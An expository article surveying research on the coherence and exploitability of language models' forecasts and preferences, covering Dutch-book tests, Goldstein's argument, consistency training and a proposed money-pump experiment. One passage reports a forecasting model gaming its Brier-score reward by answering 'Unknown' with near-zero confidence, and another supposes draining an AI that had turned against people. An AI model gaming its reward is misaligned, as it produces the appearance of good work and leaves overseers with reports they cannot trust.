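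Andrews and Sarkar also measured the models' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and the models' scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, so more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Part of this correlation is automatic, because moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent one improves its Brier score whatever the outcomes. With 14 events, an average incoherence of 0.199 adds at least 0.003 to a forecaster's Brier score, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst models. The rest of the correlation presumably comes from skills that improve both coherence and accuracy.

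GPT-OSS-120B, which dates from August 2025, was the most coherent model, ahead of Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the ranking does not simply follow general capability. One possible reason is that every model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, and these defaults may allow very different amounts of reasoning. Andrews and Sarkar don't show that the ranking would hold under other settings.

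Some of the incoherence may come from miscounting. In the example, the prompt lists 60 returns, and the three probabilities, 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model probably counted the returns in each range, and its count for the wide range, made in a separate session, was off by two. That would be an arithmetic error rather than a conflict between beliefs, although the arbitrageur's profit is the same.

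### How the question changes the profit

In further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would be in the lowest range, and the mean profit rose by 0.0024. More questions create more opportunities for contradiction, so they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly logic connected them. The mean profit from the tightly connected sets was 0.001 higher for questions about two stocks and 0.002 higher for questions about two days.

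Including the number of past returns in each range made the model more coherent, as the counting explanation predicts. Telling it to count the returns itself and then apply its judgement made it much less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company also made it much less coherent, even though a headline is useful information. A model that reads the same headline in 14 separate sessions may give it a different weight each time.

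Irrelevant remarks could also increase the profit. The researchers added a note from the person requesting the forecast, with the same wording for all 14 questions. Notes saying that the requester had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%, increased the profit significantly. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one saying that the requester knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. In the worst cases, the profit rose about tenfold.

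A gut feeling could do this. Suppose the model's initial estimate is 50% for both an event and its opposite, but the gut feeling moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The model will then give 52% for both. An arbitrageur who sells the model a $1 ticket on each outcome collects $1.04 and pays out $1, a profit of 0.02 per unit staked, which is ten times GPT-OSS-120B's normal figure.

Random variation explains little of the incoherence. At temperature 1, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions, and averaging the repetitions reduced the profit only modestly. Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt, however, reduced the profit almost to zero, so the model can evidently produce coherent forecasts when the questions appear together.

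These losses are calculated, since nobody traded on any of the forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar describe the corresponding profits as measures of incoherence, not financial returns.

### Related questions about the news

Stock returns in fixed ranges have a known logical structure, but most forecasts concern less structured events. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) used questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. For each question, GPT-4o wrote logically related ones, such as the negation or a paraphrase. The model being tested then forecast each question separately.

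Their arbitrageur trades with a market maker that changes its prices as the arbitrageur trades. Moving a price from *p* to *q* earns the arbitrageur log(*q*/*p*) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. If a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to a statement and 0.60 to its negation, the arbitrageur does best by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which earns about one cent either way. Paleka and colleagues counted any larger profit as a failure.

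This measure penalises contradictions more heavily near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.10 less than 1, and Andrews and Sarkar's measure would give both pairs 0.05 per unit staked. In Paleka and colleagues' market, the profit is nearly six times as high for this pair as for the first. That seems right for a forecaster, since a 1% risk differs greatly from an 11% risk.

They tested eight models on ten checks. The table shows results on five of the checks for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It also shows the correlation across forecasters between average violation and Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

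| Check | o1-mini failures (market / news) | Correlation with Brier score (market / news) |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation add up to 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| A paraphrase gets the same probability | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| A statement is no likelier than what it implies | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| "P and Q" fits the probabilities of P and Q | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |

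A model that reasons before it answers failed more than half the time on the simplest rule of probability. Some of the failures may have occurred because the negations GPT-4o generated don't always negate the original exactly. A language model screened out bad examples, but it could have missed some.

The most familiar check, consistency between forecasts for a statement and its negation, did not reliably predict accuracy. Forecasters that did better on it tended to be more accurate on market questions but less accurate on news questions. The conditional check was the best predictor of accuracy on market questions and also did well on news questions. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

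ArbitrageForecaster uses arbitrage to repair a model's forecasts. It asks the model a question and its negation, finds the prices that an arbitrageur's trades would lead to, and reports those prices as its forecasts. This made GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, and repeating the process helped further. But it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. A forecaster can pass seven of the ten checks by always answering 50%, much as splitting a budget evenly passes every budget test.

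### Goldstein's argument that the losses are unavoidable

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no language model can avoid all of these losses, however much data and computing power go into its training. If so, the prediction that capable agents become hard to exploit is wrong for any agent built on next-word prediction.

A model's answers come from its probabilities for the possible replies, whether the system picks the most probable reply or samples according to those probabilities. Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model's probabilities would follow the meanings of the sentences, so the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" would equal the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?".

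Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its probability between three views of how likely they are.

| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. The most probable answer is 30% when someone asks about A alone and 40% when someone asks about B alone. But the second and third views both put "A or B" at 30%, so that answer has a total probability of 0.6. A model that always gives the most probable answer will therefore say that A is 30% likely, B is 40% likely, and "A or B" is only 30% likely.

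Goldstein proposes a casino game in which the model states the price at which it would buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens. If A and B can't both happen, a model that gives A a probability of 30%, B 40%, and "A or B" only 30% will buy tickets on A for $30 and B for $40, and sell one on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. On Andrews and Sarkar's measure, a $40 loss on $300 of stakes is 0.133 per unit staked.

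A person undecided between the same three views would average them, giving 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". These figures are coherent because an average of probability distributions is also a probability distribution. According to Goldstein, a next-word predictor instead produces the most likely sentence about the probability.

The argument about preferences has the same structure. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 to each of the rankings BCA, CAB, and CBA. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.6. If answers are drawn at random, this is a milder version of the three-voter case. If the system always takes the most probable answer, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A every time, which is a stable cycle. Goldstein suggests asking the model whether it would pay a small price for each swap, but gives only a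 hypothetical example, without replies from any model.

### Training by reinforcement and reasoning before answering

Goldstein specifies in a footnote that these contradictions are inevitable only if the most probable view has a weight below 0.5. If the first view had a weight of 0.6, a model that took the most probable answer would follow that view on every question and never contradict itself. Random draws would still produce occasional contradictions, but a model that nearly always gives the same answer loses little from them, like the model that chose A over B 99% of the time.

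GPT-OSS-120B doesn't meet Goldstein's condition on most of the stock questions. If no answer had a probability above 0.5, five independent draws would match at most about 6% of the time, but 95% of its answers matched. The model was still slightly incoherent, so this must have another source, such as miscounting. The evidence on preferences also counts against a guarantee. Song and colleagues found substantial evidence of intransitivity in only 11 of 600 tests on Llama models, though many of the passes may have come from models with no clear preferences.

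Goldstein expects models to remain uncertain because developers train them to predict text. People disagree, so a model predicts text best by spreading its probability over many answers. Regularisation, a training technique, also penalises extreme predictions. Goldstein argues that a model would predict text less well if it avoided contradictions by answering some questions first and fitting the rest to them. For instance, after rejecting A and rejecting B, it would always reject "A or B", but many people accept A or accept B, and those people also accept "A or B".

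This reply is much weaker for models that developers later train with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of accurate predictions of text. Goldstein sets such training aside as irrelevant to the argument, but a reward for good forecasts doesn't train a model to preserve the variety of human opinion in its answers. The model could average the three views internally, or in its written reasoning, and then answer "21%" almost every time. The architecture doesn't rule this out, since the answer would still come from next-word probabilities, so Goldstein's case against it depends on the training objective.

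*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) attributes the problem to the training objective. Suppose a model learns from two writers, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it, and each usually writes in a distinctive style. A perfect text predictor will give the claim a higher probability when a question resembles the first writer's style. Suppose the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and a ticket pays $1 if the claim is true. A trader can sell the model the ticket for 60 cents in one style and buy it back for 40 cents in the other. More data or a larger model won't help, because the objective includes no comparison of the two answers.

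In tests of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, answers within one format were close to coherent, but bets that combined formats, or combined a claim with its negation, yielded guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked. In response to the objection that the model is right to treat style as evidence, Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about who wrote the text, but argues that the person asking can choose any style, and that this choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

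Reinforcement learning seems to help. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training models on the outcomes of their forecasts reduced arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, although the training didn't target consistency. Reasoning before answering also helps, but o1-mini's results show that it doesn't eliminate violations.

A preregistered experiment on gambles supports the same conclusion. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek for the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. At the highest reasoning setting, every model's choices and prices contradicted each other less often, but all the models remained substantially inconsistent. The improvement was largest for Anthropic and smallest for OpenAI. These results count against the expectation that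 reasoning models would avoid reversals by calculating average payoffs.

The evidence therefore contradicts the strong version of Goldstein's claim, that incoherence follows from the architecture regardless of training. It is consistent with a weaker version, that models trained on inconsistent text retain some exploitable inconsistency, and nobody has yet shown a widely used model to be free of it.

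### Separate sessions and single conversations

Goldstein's argument concerns questions asked in separate sessions, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't apply within a single conversation. Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive, and the model has already said that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely. Both answers are part of the text it is continuing, so a powerful model could be certain that its answer for "A or B" should be 70%. GPT-OSS-120B showed near-zero incoherence when it saw all 14 events in one prompt, which supports this.

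Goldstein concludes that there may be two candidates for the agent. The agent of the model is the underlying system, which is inconsistent across sessions. The agent of the context exists for one conversation and could be coherent throughout it. It might resemble a resolute chooser. After choosing A over B and B over C, it would keep A when offered C, even if the model would take C over A in a fresh session. It is unclear whether such an agent would have coherent preferences, or incoherent ones that its earlier choices overrode.

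Another reply to Goldstein is that a model might have coherent beliefs that its answers don't express. Researchers have trained classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, how likely a sentence is to be true, and these estimates can differ from what the model writes. Goldstein responds that a belief is partly a state that combines with desires to produce sensible action, and that these internal states don't produce action in that way. The dispute hardly matters for exploitability, because a trader bets against what the model writes, and coherent beliefs that its answers don't express wouldn't reduce its losses.

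If Goldstein is right, exploitability could also be useful. People could repeatedly offer the same cycle of trades to an AI system that had turned against them, draining its resources. This would work only if the model kept paying after it had seen the cycle, or if it forgot each trade but kept the same account. Goldstein suggests that shorter conversations would be safer because they leave less time for stable preferences to form.

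### The missing trading experiment

No published experiment appears to have offered a language model the trades of a money pump in sequence while showing it its holdings and earlier trades. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper's *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025) comes closest in subject. Andrews describes it as observing that models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences can be exploited directly, and Andrews and Sarkar list it among works that propose repairs. Neither description mentions a model that lost money by trading. Paleka and colleagues leave the exploitation of intransitive choices to future work. It is therefore unknown whether a model with cyclic preferences would complete the cycle of trades, notice it or refuse to trade.

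In the first stage of a two-stage experiment, a researcher could ask a model to choose between many pairs of options, in separate sessions and in both orders, and keep the triads in which its choices reliably form a cycle. The model would also state the most it would pay for each swap. Separate sessions matter because asking people about their beliefs can change what they do afterwards. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents* (2026) elicits models' beliefs and actions separately for this reason.

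In the second stage, the model would receive one of the three options and a budget. The researcher would then offer it the swaps round the cycle, each for less than the model said it would pay, under four conditions:

- Fresh sessions: each offer comes in a new session that states only the model's current holding and balance.
- Visible history: all the offers come in one conversation, with a record of every trade and fee.
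- Announced schedule: the model also sees the complete list of offers before the first one.
- Fee first: the model sees the list, and the first offer is to pay for keeping what it has, as in the dean's improved scheme.

The first condition treats the model as the agent, and the second treats the context as the agent. A model that completed the cycle only in fresh sessions would still be at risk if it managed a customer's account across conversations. The last two conditions ensure that the model knows as much as the trader, which Rabinowicz also requires for exploitation. The number of offers should be finite because, as Gustafsson discusses, agents who lack foresight can lose in some endless series of offers even if their preferences are perfectly coherent.

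Some models might accept every offer to be agreeable. Researchers can measure this by offering the same number of swaps, at the same fees, among options that the model ranks consistently. If the model pays to move down its own ranking, cyclic preferences don't explain that loss. Refusals aren't evidence that a model detected a money pump if it refuses every swap, including clear improvements. Its written reasoning could help show that it did, for example by mentioning before a refusal that the model used to own the option on offer.

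The hardest part is making the loss matter to the model. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents* points out that giving a model credible incentives in a simulation is difficult. A researcher could give the model a budget that it needs for buying searches or computing time in a later task, then check before the test that it gives up other things to save that budget. If the model spends freely even when that makes it fail the task, paying the fees in a money pump is not evidence that it was exploited.

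A similar experiment could turn Andrews and Sarkar's computed profits into real ones. After a model stated its 14 probabilities in separate sessions, the researcher would offer it the bets the linear program selected, one at a time, with the earlier bets visible. In the example with the miscounted returns, the model would have to accept three tickets at almost exactly its stated prices. If it required an expected gain of two cents per ticket, it would refuse all three. Mistral Small 3.2 would typically need a margin of about 20 cents to be equally safe.

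## Training models to choose consistently

According to the coherence argument, optimisation should remove inconsistencies that leave an agent worse off. Comparing older models with newer ones is a weak test of this, because they differ in many ways besides how much developers have optimised them. A better test is to train one model and measure its consistency before and after. Some researchers have trained models for another purpose and found that they also became more consistent, while others have trained for consistency directly.

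### Consistency as a by-product of forecasting

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, to forecast news events. Other language models wrote roughly 52,000 training questions from news articles, mostly with a person or place as the answer. For each question, Qwen3-8B gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Each answer earned a reward for being correct, plus a version of the Brier score for its stated probability, with no comparison between answers.

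The researchers then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks on the original and trained models, using yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028. The table shows the average guaranteed profit for an arbitrageur.

| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "P and Q" fits the probabilities of P and Q | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| A statement is no likelier than what it implies | 0.010 | 0.003 |
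| A paraphrase gets the same probability | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| A statement and its negation add up to 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The average fell by 15%. (Chandak and colleagues' main text reports a 44% improvement, which their detailed results don't support.) Nine of the ten checks improved, but profit from contradictions between a statement and its negation rose by 46%.

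Training for accuracy can improve consistency because contradictory probabilities always make a forecaster's error larger than it needs to be. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.50 to a statement and 0.60 to its negation. Its squared errors add up to 0.61 if the statement is true and 0.41 if it is false. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, the totals would be 0.605 and 0.405, which is 0.005 lower either way. The coherence argument describes this kind of pressure, but the reduction is tiny compared with the errors that come from not knowing the future.

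The pressure also depends on the type of question. A question such as "Who will be the next prime minister?" has no negation for the model to answer, and only about 2,000 of the training questions were yes-or-no. That may be why consistency under negation didn't improve. The figures come from one model and have no margins of error, so some of the smaller changes could be noise.

A 2023 comparison suggests that errors don't decline steadily as models grow. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested ten generations of OpenAI models on problems that tempt people into quick but wrong answers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. In one classic problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Larger models made more of these humanlike mistakes until ChatGPT, which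 mostly avoided them. Such problems have correct answers, so they test reasoning and not whether preferences are consistent.

### Imitating a Bayesian

Bayes' rule specifies how an agent should update its beliefs when it gets new evidence, so its later beliefs must be consistent with its earlier ones. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn to follow this rule. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to the same simulated user, then learned which flight the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the 624 possible users had different tastes.

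The researchers also wrote a program that solves the task exactly. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen a different flight, then recommends the flight that looks best given the users who remain.

They trained two versions of each of three models. One version learned from the flights that users preferred, and the other learned from the program's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. Random choice would score 33%, people scored 47%, and the program scored 81%.

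| Accuracy after five rounds | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models learned more from the program's guesses, which were sometimes wrong, than from the correct answers. In the first round, the correct answer depends on tastes that the model has no way of knowing. The program's guess depends only on evidence that the model has also seen, so the model can learn how to get from the evidence to the guess. Without such training, models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*.

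Qiu and colleagues report that the skill carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping on a website with real products. This is the clearest evidence of transfer from any of these training experiments. Still, all the tasks involve working out someone's tastes from their choices, so success doesn't show that a model's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 1, or that its own preferences are free of cycles.

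In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined how the training had changed the models internally. Gemma made the same choice as the program 84% of the time after training on the program's guesses, and 69% after training on correct answers. The researchers estimated each version's beliefs about a user's tastes from its internal activity. The version trained on guesses had more accurate beliefs, and altering those beliefs changed its recommendations to some extent.

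The version trained on correct answers had beliefs that contained more useful information than its recommendations reflected, and a different kind of training narrowed the gap. This bears on the reply to Goldstein that a model might have coherent beliefs that its answers don't express, but the analysis covers only the flight task.

### Training on comparisons without cycles

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, trained Llama 3 8B directly for transitivity. They took about 14,800 human judgments of which of two summaries was better and reversed 10% of them at random to imitate careless annotators. They then ranked the summaries by wins and losses and replaced the original judgments with those the ranking implied. This produced about 30,900 comparisons with no cycles. Another version of the data added questions that asked for the opposite comparison.

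| Training data | Groups of five without a cycle | Same choice in both orders | Reversed question gets the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Judgments with errors | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Cycle-free comparisons | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Cycle-free, with reversed questions | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

About three-quarters of the improvement in transitivity came from training on the flawed judgments, which contained cycles. The model apparently became more consistent mainly by learning what people value in a summary. Removing the cycles improved transitivity a little further, but the cycle-free data also contained twice as many comparisons, which may account for some of this gain.

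The last column is the most informative about transfer. Training on cycle-free comparisons did not improve consistency on reversed questions, even though they concerned the same kind of summaries. Consistency on reversed questions improved only when the researchers trained on them too. The test summaries came from the same dataset as the training summaries, so the experiment can't show whether the model also became more consistent about gambles or moral dilemmas.

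(Asking models to reason step by step was no substitute for training. In Liu and colleagues' tests of ten models on three tasks, it lowered transitivity in 29 of 30 cases and left it unchanged in the other.)

Models can also learn from their own output. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models on artificial texts and then on texts the models had generated. The models' beliefs gradually became coherent.

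The closest experiment on budget choices that Andrews cites is by Aguiar and Kashaev, who trained a time-series model on synthetic purchases that satisfied GARP. The training made the model better at predicting what consumers would buy, which is different from making consistent purchases itself.

### Installing a utility function

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster gave a model a specific utility function. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose between portfolios as if it were maximising

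V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. One version had a target β of 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, and the other had a target of 0.0045. The untrained model's own β was about 0.009, so both targets made it less averse to risk.

Suppose one portfolio has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%. With β at 0.0045, their utilities are 7.75 and 5.84, so the model should prefer the first. With β at 0.0001, the utilities are 9.95 and 11.86, so it should prefer the second. Training adjusted the gap between the model's scores for "A" and "B" until that gap was proportional to the difference in utility. For the version with the lower target, a difference of 1.91 should make the model choose the better portfolio 87% of the time.

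On pairs of portfolios that were not in the training data, the estimated values of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their standard errors, both lie outside. The differences from the targets are unimportant in practice, because they change the utility of even the riskier portfolio in the example by less than a tenth of a percentage point of return.

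Training the model only to match the target utilities did not make it consistent in every respect. The researchers then trained new versions with extra penalties for several kinds of inconsistency. The table shows each version's scores for independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, where 1 is perfect.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Irrelevant alternatives | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|
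| Untrained | 0.920 | 0.994 |
| β = 0.0045, utility only | 0.587 | 0.999 |
| β = 0.0045, extra penalties | 0.800 | 0.958 |
| β = 0.0001, utility only | 0.355 | 1.000 |
| β = 0.0001, extra penalties | 0.948 | 1.000 |

Training on utilities alone made the model much more sensitive to a third portfolio that nobody should choose. That training used only pairs, so it didn't discourage the model from changing its relative scores when a third option appeared. The extra penalties reversed much of this effect. But with the higher target, five of 120 triads now formed cycles, even though one of the penalties was specifically for cycles. With the lower target, the researchers also changed the scale of the scores, the number of training examples and the length of training, so the penalties may not explain all of the improvement.

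Every test used portfolios. Whether the model would show the same attitude to risk when buying insurance, or choosing between medical treatments, remains unknown.

### Penalties computed from a model's own answers

Most of these trials relied on information from outside the model: the outcomes of events, the recommendations of a program, human judgments or a utility function chosen by the researchers. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes penalties that don't need such information. A researcher generates questions whose logical relations are known in advance, collects the model's answers and calculates how inconsistent they are. Training could then reduce this inconsistency.

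Each of the three penalties comes from a theorem that says exactly when an agent's answers fit some set of beliefs or preferences:

- **Beliefs.** The model states probabilities for related events, and the penalty is the largest guaranteed profit from betting against them.
- **Preferences.** The model divides budgets at varying prices, and the penalty is 1 minus the CCEI.
- **Both together.** The model divides budgets between tickets that pay out in different circumstances, and the penalty measures how far its choices are from fitting any single combination of beliefs and attitude to risk.

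The third penalty uses a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. Suppose an agent has 100 points to spend in each round on rain tickets, which pay $1 if it rains tomorrow, and dry tickets, which pay $1 if it stays dry. In the first round, rain tickets cost 2 points each and dry tickets cost 1. The agent buys 35 rain tickets and 30 dry ones. In the second round, both cost 1 point, and it buys 40 rain tickets and 60 dry ones.

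These choices satisfy GARP, because the agent couldn't have afforded the second bundle in the first round. But no probability of rain can explain both choices if the agent dislikes risk or is indifferent to it. Such an agent would buy more rain tickets than dry tickets at twice the price only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. It would buy more dry tickets at equal prices only if it thought dry weather at least as likely as rain.

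The general test finds such contradictions without information about the agent's beliefs or utility function. If an agent maximises expected utility, the price of each ticket it buys is proportional to the probability of the payout times the value of an extra dollar in that case. The test compares larger payouts with smaller ones and multiplies the ratios of their ticket prices. It uses sets of comparisons in which every circumstance and every round appears equally often on the larger and smaller sides, so the probabilities and the effects of each round's budget cancel out.

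Each remaining ratio is the value of an extra dollar at a larger payout divided by its value at a smaller one. For an agent that doesn't like risk, the product of these ratios can't be greater than 1. In the example, the product is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2, so the agent fails.

To turn this into a penalty, Andrews counts one payout as larger than another only if it would still be larger after shrinking by a given percentage. The penalty is the smallest percentage that removes the contradiction. In the example, shrinking the 35 rain tickets by about 14% leaves 30, which is no more than the number of dry tickets in that round. The rain payout then no longer counts as larger, so the agent passes and the penalty is about 0.14. A computer can find the penalty by solving a series of linear programs.

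An agent can fail this test for good reasons. Someone who needs $35 for a taxi if it rains might buy 35 rain tickets whatever they cost, then spend most of the remaining points on dry tickets. Echenique and Saito's version of the test allows money to be worth more in some circumstances than in others. People who prefer known odds to unknown ones also fail the standard version, but Andrews thinks this preference may be desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty.

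So far, the penalties are mostly a proposal. Researchers have measured Dutch-book profits and the CCEI for language models. But Andrews reports no training run that used any of the three penalties, and writes that joint tests of this kind on language models' choices "appear not to exist". Andrews also suggests having a second model search for questions that expose contradictions, and penalising a model whose answers change when the same question is reworded. If these penalties worked, they might reduce the order and wording effects that a trader could exploit.

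### Trivial rules and unwanted goals

A model can avoid all three penalties without giving useful answers. It could assign a probability of 25% to each of the four ranges of stock returns, and add these up for every combination of ranges. Its forecasts would be coherent whatever the company or the news. It could also spend half its budget on each kind of ticket in every round. This rule always passes GARP. It would also pass the joint test, because an agent with a particular aversion to risk would do the same if it thought the two outcomes were equally likely. But the model would be ignoring how likely each outcome is, so it would spend as much on tickets for an asteroid strike tomorrow as on tickets for no strike.

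Models can learn such shortcuts in training. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded forecasts using only their version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. This was safe because a guess with a probability of zero could neither gain nor lose points. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the share to about 4%. A penalty for inconsistency would presumably need a similar addition, since a model could avoid the penalty entirely by giving consistent answers that contain no information.

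Models that use all the available information and choose consistently can still pursue very different goals. Buchanan and Foster's two versions of Llama would choose opposite portfolios in the example above, but each choice would fit the utility function that the researchers gave that version. A model that reversed every choice of a perfectly transitive model would also be perfectly transitive, although it would always pick the option that the other model ranked lowest.

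The exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues estimated illustrate the problem. Suppose GPT-4o usually, but not always, chose as if one Japanese life were worth ten American ones. Training could reduce the penalty for inconsistency to zero either by making every choice fit the ten-to-one rate or by making the model value all lives equally.

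## Whether the tests measure the predicted exploitability

The coherence argument predicts that capable agents will stop losing things they care about to adversaries who know no more than they do. No test so far fully reproduces that situation. The table compares each test with the five conditions it must meet to bear on the prediction. The last row covers simulated businesses because nobody appears to have published the money-pump experiment.

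| Test | Fixed objects of preference | Same agent throughout | Loss the agent cares about | Adversary without extra information | Weaker and stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget tasks | Yes, amounts of goods | In some versions | No | No adversary | Few, none recent |
| Pairwise choices | Mostly | No | Rarely | No adversary | Yes |
| Gambles and framing | Yes, sums of money | No | No | No adversary | Yes |
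| Dutch books | Yes, sums of money | No | No | Computed only | Yes |
| Simulated businesses | Yes, profit | Yes | By instruction | No | Yes |

Dutch book tests come closest to using a fair adversary, since Andrews and Sarkar's bettor knows no more about the stock than the model does. But the bettor sees all 14 answers together, while the model sees one question at a time.

### One model in many sessions

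Most of the tests use a new session for each question, so a preference for A over B and a preference for B over C may come from sessions that share only the underlying model.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how much such sessions agree. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason several times about the same case, such as how likely a player in the party game Werewolf was to be the werewolf. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability several times. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so two sessions can disagree because their reasoning led to different conclusions. The sessions still had a good deal in common, since answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions that followed another.

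The best reply to this objection is that an outsider can profit from inconsistencies between sessions. Suppose a company has a model answer its suppliers' emails, with a new session for each email and one bank account for all of them. If the model sells a mug for $8 in one session and buys it back for $10 in the next, the company loses $2 each time, even though no single session made both trades.

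This reply shows that separate answers can matter, but it makes the company the victim. The developer, which could lose a customer, is under pressure to prevent the loss. The developer might respond by giving every session a record of past trades, without changing the model's preferences.

A record might not be enough, because models can also be inconsistent within a conversation. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models some of a patient's measurements and obtained each model's probability that the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements in a second turn and obtained a new probability. By Bayes' rule, the new probability should follow from the model's first answer and its estimates of how likely the extra measurements were with and without diabetes. The mean squared gap between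 the model's new probability and the one Bayes' rule implied ranged from 0.06 to 0.25, so even the most consistent model was typically off by about 24 percentage points.

Some of this gap may come from the difficulty of estimating how likely an exact combination of measurements is. But that can't explain why the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first for every model except GPT-4o, even though the models had more information when they gave the second.

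### Choices with nothing at stake

When a test asks a model to choose between a kayak and a horse, the model receives neither. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tried to give choices a consequence by making 20 models do whatever they chose. The models picked which of two questions to answer in one experiment, and which of two professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval collection to begin in another. A third experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors.

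More capable models formed fewer cycles when choosing between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Some of this came from position bias. Without the six models that most favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. For professional tasks, the correlation shrank to −0.25 among the 13 models without a strong position bias and was also not significant. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues reply that intransitive choices are incoherent whatever causes them. For exploitability, that reply is fair as long as the trader controls the order of the options.

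Having to do the less preferred task is a consequence, but one that may not matter to the model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to seven models' choices, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking.

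Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome. Excluding ties, they preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an appeal for more effort beat entries written without one 76.8% of the time, so the tasks left room for improvement.

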